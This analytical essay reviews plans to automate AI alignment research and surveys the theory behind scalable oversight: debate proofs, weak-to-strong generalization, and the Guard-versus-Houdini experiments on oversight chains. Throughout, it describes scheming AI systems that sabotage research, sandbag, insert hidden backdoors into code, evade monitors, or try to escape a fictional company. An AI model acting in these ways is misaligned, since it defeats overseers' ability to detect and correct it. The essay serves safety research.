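Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because they could keep testing it without anything terrible happening in the meantime. Alignment researchers may not get such second chances. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Capabilities researchers do get second chances, and however muddled their daily work becomes, developers can ultimately check it against revenue or the world's output of chips and electricity. Unlike judgements of alignment, these measures don't depend on anybody's opinion.

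If capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, effort spent on automating alignment research can reduce how far it lags behind but never eliminate the lag. Carlsmith accepts that this is very possible. He expects laws or shared norms will have to hold back the least cautious developers even if automating alignment research goes well.

Carlsmith has several replies to the claim that experiments cannot help at all. He agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world when it had the chance, but people often predict behaviour they have never observed. For example, he can be confident that his friend Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. A superintelligence also might not be able to take over as soon as it existed. Researchers might keep it confined and examine its internal workings without putting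 it to use, which should be much easier than confining a system that is also doing useful work.

The comparison with Bob is less reassuring than it sounds. Bob has presumably had many other chances to hurt people, and billions of people much like him handle knives every day without stabbing anyone. We have no similar record for an AI system with a real chance of taking power, and a scheming system would have behaved well until it had that chance. Carlsmith does call the problem of AI systems subverting tests crucial.

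He is also somewhat reassured that bad evaluation slows capabilities research too. A model that cheats on coding tests or flatters its users is less useful for building better models or curing cancer, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these problems. But he sees limits to this. Mistakes in safety work can do far more harm, and companies might automate capabilities research first and only later work out how to supervise science that is harder to measure, when little time is left and the systems are more likely to scheme.

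### An untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty

Some critics base their case against bootstrapping on human overconfidence rather than on a theory of how AI systems behave. They say that AI companies plan to use an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, which the companies themselves doubt humans can solve. They add that people generally underestimate problems they don't understand and overestimate methods they haven't tried. They compare the companies to a space agency that builds rockets out of wood because nobody has invented metalworking, and is reassured by having switched from maple to oak. They conclude that nobody should proceed this way when failure could be catastrophic.

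This argument can't establish that the method will fail, but it does affect who bears the burden of proof. The critics are right that a lack of specific objections would not make the plan safe. But the method is no longer entirely untried, since AI agents have reduced some alignment failures in small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that its results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Most objections to bootstrapping concern that kind of research.

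Carlsmith defends the plan by comparing it with people solving alignment alone. An aligned superintelligence could do first-rate alignment research, so he argues that building a human-level system that can do this research safely should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could align a superintelligence alone could therefore build the human-level system first and have its help with the rest. He also notes that people don't usually object to AI doing other difficult work, such as cancer research or AI development.

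His comparison is persuasive if someone will build a superintelligence soon, but less so if not building one is an option. The critics acknowledge that a company might think its own risky plan better than a rival's even riskier one, but they want such a company to say openly that its plan is dangerous and that it would support a worldwide halt. Carlsmith lists four alternatives: alignment turning out to be easy, AI taking a long time to become so capable, a sustained global slowdown, or using AI to develop working computer copies of human brains. People can't choose the first two, and he thinks it unwise to count on the others.

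### Whether automation reduces what people must check

A plan to automate alignment research might have AI agents try thousands of training methods while people test the resulting models and keep whatever works. *Automation collapse*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such a plan doesn't avoid the hard theoretical questions, because people still face them when they ask why they should trust the tests.

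One objection involves a hypothetical research agent that can train models, generate data, ask people for ratings and run a set of safety tests. It invents a training method, and the model it trains passes the tests. People might trust the result because they have studied the method and understand why it should produce safe models, but this means checking the AI's reasoning, which may be difficult. Or they might trust it because they have good reason to think that the agent, its working environment and the tests would together catch any unsafe model. But then people have designed a procedure that takes in data and produces safe, capable AI systems, which is itself an alignment method. The supposedly automated plan is then a human-written one, with the details filled in by the AI.

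Such a plan needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe, just as any human-written method would, and the known difficulties all apply. A model might detect that an argument contains a flaw without being able to point it out to a human. People might make the same mistake however an assistant rephrases the question. A long series of steps might be dangerous as a whole even if a person has approved each one.

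A reader of *Automation collapse* restated the point in a way that its authors accepted. People can learn whether a process produces safe models by examining its design or by running it and looking at the results. Examining the design requires an argument for why it is safe. Looking at the results also requires an argument, because someone has to explain why unsafe models would not have produced the same results.

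One of the paper's examples is about honeypots, tests in which a model has a tempting opportunity to misbehave. An agent searching for signs of misalignment could reword a harmless request repeatedly until one version happened to trick the model into behaving badly. The final wording might look natural and make the model seem misaligned, even though the problem would almost never arise in normal use. A person has to know how the agent found this evidence to judge it fairly. The same applies to favourable results, since passing a test after a thousand attempts at training is weaker evidence than passing it the first time.

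This is more a demand on bootstrapping than a reason it must fail. *Automation collapse* says that the collapse isn't necessarily bad, because an automated plan could still make progress much faster. A single safety case for a testing procedure might also cover thousands of methods that agents later invent, if it accounts for the pressure that so many attempts put on the tests. But the paper recommends asking whether less automation would be enough. If developers have good reason to believe that an agent would find a dangerous honeypot whenever one exists, they may be able to train a simpler attacking model instead, which rewrites situations until the target misbehaves. They could start sooner with a weaker model, which would be easier to contain and less likely to be misaligned.

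### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith gives the fullest reply to these objections. He proposes first automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, then using a large amount of that research to make the conceptual work safe to automate.

The first stage relies on people's good record of judging experiments and mathematical proofs. Alignment experiments are also unusually convenient because researchers can inspect and change any part of a model, the experiments run at computer speed, and many need far less computing power than capabilities research does. That last advantage could disappear if the initial training of models turned out to cause scheming, since researchers would then have to repeat that training in many different ways, and each run takes a lot of computing power.

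In the second stage, huge numbers of automated experiments would improve how people evaluate work. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few suspects could invent one so good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

To get better at evaluating AI outputs, researchers can use questions whose answers they already know. They could have one AI argue for the right answer and another for the wrong one, and see which forms of debate help a judge who doesn't know the answer to find it. Or they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Philosophy and forecasting resemble the hardest alignment research more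 closely. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them, or ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a simple civilisation and asking AI systems to predict its future.

To evaluate the process, researchers would study how a model's behaviour extends from one kind of task to another. If they can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second, which gives them evidence about how it would do on the third. They can also examine the model's written reasoning and internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. With enough automated labour, they could do this for a very wide range of situations.

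The plan would be circular if people needed a lot of new conceptual research before they could automate any of it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't, just as developers can probably build an AI that does physics without making many physics discoveries themselves. But he grants that major conceptual advances might be necessary. He also warns that alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work for models to learn from.

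Scheming makes every part of the plan harder. A scheming system could sabotage its research in ways designed to survive review, or deliberately do worse research than it could (sandbagging). It could also behave misleadingly in the experiments on how behaviour extends to new tasks. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems capable of expert alignment research might not be schemers either if they arrived soon and resembled those models. If they were schemers, people would have to detect and remove the scheming, or restrict the systems to research that people can check very thoroughly. He finds relying on schemers frightening even for that, and thinks people should do it only until they can rule scheming out.

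How well the plan answers Yudkowsky depends on the second stage. In the first, people only have to recognise good experiments, which they have some record of doing, rather than a good solution to alignment as a whole. But every exercise in the second stage uses a question whose answer somebody knows. A debate method that works for string theory and for planted errors in philosophy might still fail on a question where all the experts share a mistake, as everyone at Yudkowsky's foundation does. Success on many different exercises would make such a failure less likely, and it is hard to see what better evidence people could get in advance.

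The plan is least vulnerable to undetected errors where later experiments can expose them, and most vulnerable when somebody has to put the results together. Carlsmith says a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because people have to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to do the most damage at this step. More automated research could make matters worse by adding a lot of evidence that depends on the same assumptions. It would help more to assign some agents to find those assumptions and design experiments in which the assumptions would fail.

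Carlsmith's plan is compatible with *Automation collapse*, since he also expects people to need an argument for trusting their tests. Many of his proposed experiments would supply evidence for such an argument. The plan also partly answers the objection to working on a problem of unknown difficulty, because the early research would help show how hard the problem is. Even if people never safely automate all of alignment research, Carlsmith expects the experimental part to produce evidence of danger that could persuade developers and governments to slow down.

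## What has been proved about weak supervisors of strong systems

Arguments about whether people can recognise good alignment work are hard to settle, partly because they rely on intuitions about systems that nobody has built. Some researchers have turned to mathematics and proved that, under certain assumptions, a weak judge can get correct answers from far more capable systems, and a model can surpass the teacher whose labels it learned from. If the proofs are valid, critics can dispute only the assumptions.

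### Building harder answers from easier ones

Iterated amplification is a training procedure rather than a theorem, but the debate proofs rely on the same idea of splitting up a hard question. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones, several copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the results. Developers then train the model to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce together. With copies of the improved model, the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The model's answers are random at first, so it begins by learning what the person can do alone.

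One of their test problems involves a rule for shuffling 64 items. A person has to work out where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, but can look up the result of only one. The person asks one copy of the model where the item will be after six shuffles, asks another where an item in that position will be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. A model that can handle six shuffles can therefore help to teach 13, and later 26. It learns two or three shuffles from the person alone, and four more doublings take it to 63, the most in the test.

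Each answer depends on two earlier ones, so mistakes can build up. If the model got 1% of the easiest questions wrong and nothing corrected the errors, it would get about 15% wrong after four doublings. In that case *k*, the factor by which error grows from one generation to the next, is about 2. In practice, the model learned this and four other toy problems almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved questions.

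A hand-written program split up the problems in these tests, so, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the tests are not evidence that people can break up real problems. The procedure assumes that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy alone. For example, to compare two designs for a city's transit system, the copies could separately estimate costs, likely use and the effects on different groups of passengers, and the person would decide how to weigh these estimates. The improvement can be small, because a single copy can still learn from a team that does only 10% better.

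### How a judge can settle a question without solving it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems, both trained to win, argue for competing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal draws on complexity theory, in which an algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve. NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a proof that the answer is yes. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long, such as working out who wins a version of Go with a limited number of turns when both sides play perfectly.

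A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve problems in P, and a judge who checks a single system's answers can handle NP. In a debate, a second system can reply to the first. When Alice and Bob each make one statement, Alice can win if she has a statement that keeps the judge on her side whatever Bob replies. In a longer debate, she needs an opening statement that leaves her with a winning response to every reply, and so on through the later rounds. Every problem in PSPACE has this alternating form, with a final check that a polynomial-time judge can carry out. Irving and colleagues concluded that a debate with a polynomial number of statements can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

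They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. The two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong figure. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The judge only has to add up some figures and test one number, and doubling the range would add one round. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

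A judge does not need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob point to one he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. They proved that, for any problem a debate of polynomial length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

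Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, had to know how many primes were in each half to catch Alice. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and say the method depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, a question they leave to experiment.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They had no solution, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

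A standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides all the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. If Bob picks a range at random each round and Alice splits it into ten again, the chance that his range still contains a factor after six rounds is one in a million. Alice will almost always win, even though both of them can easily tell that her answer is false.

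In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid this by requiring Alice to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. They proved that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, so a rater could check a long legal contract by reading a few sentences.

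Real judges disagree, so the paper also covers judgements that are partly random. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. The AI must estimate what share of people would agree that the method is flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if its estimate is close enough to their figure. The proof requires that small changes in such figures have a limited effect on the conclusion, so that if every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points.

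The number of judgements then grows with *K* squared. Even a fixed number of judgements may still be impractical. With the constants in the written protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million human judgements when *K* is 1. These constants come from a proof that was not designed to keep them low, and the paper's machine-checked version uses different ones.

The other limitation is that the whole argument has to be written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to justify an answer briefly in terms another AI can check, while a version that a person can judge would be far too long to produce. Debaters would then have to split up the long version as they go and explore only a small part of it, and this makes obfuscation possible again.

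### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), describes a debate protocol that gives Bob an easier job. Alice still divides the question into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice chooses which claim to pursue and gains points by correctly saying whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

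In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range and hides the problem again, he will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

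The risk is now to an honest Alice, because Bob could cast a little doubt on each of many true claims until the conclusion looked unlikely. To rule this out, the proof requires a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, when each supporting claim has at most a small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρp of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the argument certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

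Stability also affects how many debates developers must run to get a useful training signal. With ten claims per round and six rounds, ordinary recursive debate might need about a million debates, while prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4 needs roughly 4,000, ignoring constant factors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in this protocol, an honest Alice with a stable argument can win if she knows the answer to every smaller question that comes up. They also proved that Bob has a strategy that wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. If the only available arguments are unstable, true answers lose too. Rejecting true answers is safer than accepting false ones, but it might make the protocol useless for some questions. A safety assessment that needs many separate premises to be true would be about as delicate as a mathematical proof.

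Important gaps remain between these results and a working system. The limit on Bob's computing power relative to Alice's grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, and ten claims already contribute a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that Bob's strategy exists, but it constructs the strategy with a procedure that can't be run because it requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something close to the strategy. The guarantee also covers only average performance over many questions, which is less reassuring if one of them is whether to deploy a dangerous model.

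Proofs can also be wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three researchers found and corrected before joining as authors. In the corrected version, Bob estimates the probability of each combination of claims, so he can allow for several claims being wrong together because they share an assumption, which is useful for safety assessments. This partly answers the objection by Bowkis and colleagues that existing methods can't recombine dependent probabilities, though only for the few claims in a single round.

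Another approach needs only one debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two systems are equally able and that one is truthful. In their method, a single AI proves to a judge that it has carried out a task correctly. No such method can work for every task that relies on human judgements, because some tasks go wrong if even one judgement is wrong, and the judge would have to check them all. But if the result can change only when more than 5% of the judgements are wrong, a cheating AI has to falsify more than 5% of them, and checking 100 at random would catch this over 99% of the time. The method is mainly based on this idea, but it also has to check that the AI asked the right questions. As with prover-estimator debate, the judge can save effort only when the outcome doesn't depend on just a few judgements.

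### When a student can surpass its teacher

Debate and amplification help the supervisor judge better. In weak-to-strong generalization, the supervisor's labels stay imperfect, but a strong model trained on them performs better than the supervisor. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the strong model's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The misfit is how much the strong model still disagrees with the supervisor's labels after training. All three quantities are averages of squared differences. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.15.

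The proof is geometric and treats each possible labelling of the data as a point, with points further apart if their labels differ more. The labellings that the student can learn form a region. The teacher's labels are a point outside it, and training takes the student to the nearest point inside. The proof assumes that the true labels are also in the region, and that the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The angle at the student between the lines to the teacher and the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, so it would not have been at the nearest point. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, by Pythagoras's theorem extended to obtuse angles.

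The region is convex if developers adjust only the last layer of a network, but usually not if they adjust all of it. Charikar and colleagues also showed that the result roughly holds when the student can only approximate the truth and has a limited number of examples. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to tasks where a model chooses between categories. Related results include an extra error term, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) notes that the student is sure to outperform its supervisor only if the misfit is larger than this term.

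The theorem is unusually practical because developers can measure misfit without knowing the true answers. But it also implies that developers should not expect much help with some of the most worrying mistakes. If a student can reproduce its teacher's labels exactly, errors included, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. For example, human raters' preference for an assertive tone is a simple pattern that a capable model could easily learn. A more capable student can learn more of its teacher's mistakes, so the guaranteed gain might shrink as the capability gap grows.

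Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar limit by analysing training itself in a simplified mathematical model. The student improves at first, then stalls at a distance from the truth that depends on the teacher's bias. Halving the bias halves the distance at which the proof stops guaranteeing progress. The student must also start fairly close to the truth, or it fails in this model even with correct labels. Language models get this starting point from pre-training, the early stage when they learn to predict text. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models, and found that weak-to-strong generalization appears quite abruptly as pre-training proceeds.

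### Limiting harm while a system is running

Overseers can also restrict a system after training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves a guarantee for one way of doing this, and the guarantee does not depend on the system's motives. Developers choose the share of steps on which they will tolerate a harmful outcome, such as 5%. The agent proposes several actions, and several weaker overseers score each one against a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty on an action grows with the gap between its scores and the default's, and a caution level determines how much the penalty counts.

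Each harmful outcome raises the caution level by 0.95, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless steps cancel out one harmful outcome. If harm kept happening more than once every 20 steps, caution would rise until the agent always chose the default. The long-run rate of harm therefore can't stay above 5%, even if the agent is trying to cause harm.

This guarantee holds only if somebody notices each harmful outcome and the default is safe. A flaw that an agent hides in its successor might go unnoticed for months, during which the controller would become less cautious. The guarantee also limits only how often harm occurs, so a catastrophe that ends human control would count as one bad step. This makes it better suited to frequent, recoverable mistakes.

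### Correct answers and safe motives

The debate proofs treat human judgement as correct, apart from random variation. In effect, they define the right answer as whatever people would conclude if they carefully checked every step. If those people would all make the same mistake, a perfect debate would reach the same wrong conclusion. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open how to handle judges who are wrong about some questions.

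Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, but this corrects only mistakes that the raters do not share. The protocols could still let a few reliable judgements cover a lot of work, but they cannot make up for judges who misunderstand the question.

Even if all of a system's answers are correct, they do not show what it will do when nobody is checking. Irving and colleagues hold debates during training, and suggest that once the system is in use it can give its opening answer without a debate. That is sensible if the system has learned to be honest, but a scheming system could have learned that honesty wins debates and behave differently when it expected no opponent. The theorems describe which strategies win the game, and systems with different motives can use the same winning strategy.

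Some proposals therefore add checks on the system itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person repeatedly inspects the current model during training, with that model's help. The theory of amplification does not establish whether these inspections would reveal a hidden aim, because that depends on the available tools.

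Other proofs account for motives, but only by assuming them. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that can either act or ask for approval, while a person can either trust it or check its work. They prove that when the agent gains by acting more independently, the person cannot be worse off, provided that asking is a burden to the agent and both sides' incentives share a suitable common part. They treat these conditions as a specification for designers to meet. But giving an agent such incentives is much of what alignment is supposed to achieve. If developers only believe that the agent has them, the theorem gives no further reason to trust it to help judge its successor.

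## Models that estimate whether a chain of oversight holds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a chain of AI overseers would fail. In such a chain, which they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one that people do not yet trust, and the stronger model then becomes the trusted overseer at the next step. The proofs about debate and weak supervision describe what ideal players could achieve, so they do not give the probability that a chain of real models would hold from end to end. Engels, Baek and colleagues had in mind the limits that regulators set on such probabilities for other dangerous technologies. In the United States, for example, a nuclear reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damaging its core.

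### Rating overseers and evaders

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard and is usually more capable. They borrow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. If the Houdini's rating is *D* points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)). The Guard therefore wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 9% when it is 400 points behind, and 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

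Each AI model has one rating for how well it plays the Guard in a particular game and another for how well it plays the Houdini. The researchers took a third rating, for general capability, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to go through three phases as its general capability grows. At first the model is too weak to play properly, and a little more capability makes no difference. Skill then rises roughly in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then stays flat. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series, and finally 21, so a model that has found this rule cannot improve further. They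 asked language models to write programs that play the game, and the programs' results showed all three phases.

### The four oversight games

Fourteen language models then played four games that stand in for real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out through discussion which of the six players is secretly working against them (the Houdini). In Debate, the Houdinis argue for three rounds and the Guard judges. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a program and the Guard has to say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides, after five simulated months, whether the AI escaped.

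How steeply each role's skill rises with general capability matters for a chain of overseers. The slopes differed a lot between games. This table lists them with the researchers' estimates for a chain that spans 400 points of general capability.

| Game | Guard's skill as capability rises | Houdini's skill as capability rises | Estimated chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
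| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code looks the most worrying because the Houdini gains more from extra capability than the Guard does, but a straight-line extrapolation may exaggerate how far future Houdinis would pull ahead. More capable Houdinis won more often only because more of their flaws worked. The Guard was equally likely to spot a working flaw whichever model had written it. This improvement should run out when nearly every attempt works.

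### Multiplying the steps

The chain holds only if the Guard wins at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the Guard's chances of winning each step. The result depends on two gaps between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The general gap, *g*, is how much more capable the Houdini is overall. The domain gap, *s*, is how far the Houdini's rating at evading oversight exceeds the Guard's rating at overseeing.

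In the simplest version, both slopes are 1, so each extra point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. A Houdini only as capable as the first Guard would then have a rating *s* − *g* points above the Guard's, or below it if this number is negative. If developers split the general gap into *n* equal steps, each Houdini is *g*/*n* points more capable than the Guard it faces. Its lead is therefore

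*D* = *s* − *g* + *g*/*n*

at every step, because Guards and Houdinis improve together. The chance that the whole chain holds is the Elo formula's result for this *D*, raised to the power *n*.

Suppose the general gap is 1,000 points and the domain gap is 400. In a single step, the Houdini is 400 points ahead and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With one intermediate model there are two steps, and each Houdini is 100 points behind its Guard. The Guard wins each step 64% of the time, and both steps 41% of the time. Six steps are best, with the Guard winning each step 92% of the time and all six about 62% of the time. With more than six, each step is only slightly safer and there are more chances to fail, so a chain of 20 steps would hold only 44% of the time.

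Now suppose the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 700. One step succeeds 1.7% of the time, but two steps succeed only 0.5%, because each Houdini is still 450 points ahead and the Guard has to win twice.

The examples differ in the sign of *s* − *g*, which is negative if the game favours the Guard when both players are equally capable, and positive if it favours the Houdini. In the first example it is −600, so smaller steps give the Guard a large lead. In the second it is +200, so the Guard would probably lose even to an equally capable Houdini. No step can then give the Guard even odds, and each additional step multiplies the total probability of success by less than a half. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is also best when the two gaps are equal.

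Extra steps are not always worthwhile, even when the game favours the Guard. If the Guard has an advantage of only 50 points at equal capability and the general gap is 100, one step succeeds 43% of the time and two steps 25%. Intermediate models help when the game favours the Guard and the gap is large enough for the gain in safety at each step to outweigh the risk added by the extra step.

The same arithmetic bears on whether bootstrapping could continue indefinitely. With equal slopes, the chance that a chain holds falls toward zero as steps are added. In the first example, climbing another 1,000 points in the same way would again have a 62% chance of success, so the chance of completing both climbs would be 39%. If overseeing improves faster than evading, the Guard's lead grows and each step is safer than the last. With a lead of 200 points at the first step and 100 more at each later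 step, even an endless chain would have about a 52% chance of holding. If the lead stayed at 200, a chain of ten steps would have only a 6% chance. The slopes therefore matter more than any single success rate. However, a lead that keeps growing requires that the Guard never reach the top of its curve. If it did while Houdinis kept improving, training more capable Guards would no longer help.

### How much the estimates can bear

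The models in the experiment had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The estimates for a gap of 400 therefore come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, and they assume that performance in neither role levels off. In a shorter online version of the paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and Kantamneni write that the chance of success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, which requires extrapolating even further.

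Debate appears much safer than the other games, mostly because of how the researchers scored it. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. A judge who knew the answer to about 3% of the questions and guessed the rest would match the 51.7% estimate. The encouraging finding about Debate is that judges improved with capability while debaters hardly did, although judges barely improved on one of the four sets of questions.

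All four estimates are far below the standards for reactors. For a chain of ten steps to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 times, which would require the Guard to have a lead of about 2,000 points at each step. An experiment with a few hundred games could not confirm a failure rate that low, even if the games were realistic.

Engels and colleagues also consider the case where developers have to succeed repeatedly. Suppose each complete chain of nested oversight has the same probability *p* of ending in permanent loss of control. The chance of keeping control through *m* chains is then (1 − *p*)^*m*. The control half-life is the time until this chance falls to 50%, which takes ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*) chains. If *p* is 10%, the half-life is about 6.6 chains. Developers could make the half-life last more years by lowering *p* or by running chains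 less often.

The formula treats *p* as constant, which may be too pessimistic if developers learn from each success. If *p* started at 10% and halved every time, the chance of keeping control would never drop below about 81%, so there would be no half-life. If more capable systems are harder to oversee, *p* would rise and control would not last as long as the formula predicts.

### Whether one step affects the next

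Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90% chance of holding. If the steps were independent, they would all hold 35% of the time. But if every step depended on the same thing, such as whether one method of detecting schemers works, the steps would all hold or fail together, and the chain would hold 90% of the time. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the same effect in AI agents that carry out long series of tasks. When successes cluster, the agent completes the whole series more often than the product of the separate chances suggests.

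Every step in a chain has to hold, so spreading the failures across different chains makes it more likely that any given chain contains one. This does not conflict with the warning by Bowkis and colleagues about correlated evidence, which concerned many tests of one model, only one of which has to expose it.

Dependence can also weaken a chain. A Guard might approve a system that has no hidden aim but has become slightly worse at noticing problems, which would lower the chance of success at the next step. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models something similar within a single agent's work, where one mistake makes the next more likely and human correction reduces the effect. It cites experiments in which language models became less accurate after researchers put mistakes into their earlier steps, though models that reasoned before answering did not. Nobody has measured how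 much of a defect in oversight passes from one generation of AI models to the next.

### Adversaries who are playing a part

The Houdinis in these games were ordinary models that Engels and colleagues had told to play the adversary. One model refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. They would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but could not do this with proprietary ones. A system that had learned to evade oversight over many rounds of training would probably be harder to catch, so the estimates may be too optimistic in this respect.

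The estimates are also pessimistic because they assume that every Houdini is trying to win, whereas a real system might not try to escape oversight. In the two-step example above, the Guard beats an adversary 64% of the time at each step, so the chain holds 41% of the time if every system is hostile. If only one new system in ten were an adversary and the others were harmless, each step would be safe 96% of the time and the chain would hold 93% of the time. Estimating the probability that people lose control therefore also requires an estimate of how often training produces an adversary.

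The move from one step to the next is harder to justify. Once a Guard wins, the model treats the Houdini as a trustworthy overseer for the next game. But catching a hidden flaw shows that the system that wrote it is hostile. Bootstrapping would still require developers to find a way to align that system or train another, and the games measure only detection and containment.

### Capability and skill at oversight

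Some of the weaker models in the counting game did not fit the expected curve. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure how well a model suits human preferences. If so, a 400-point gap in ratings might correspond to quite different gaps in the abilities that matter for oversight.

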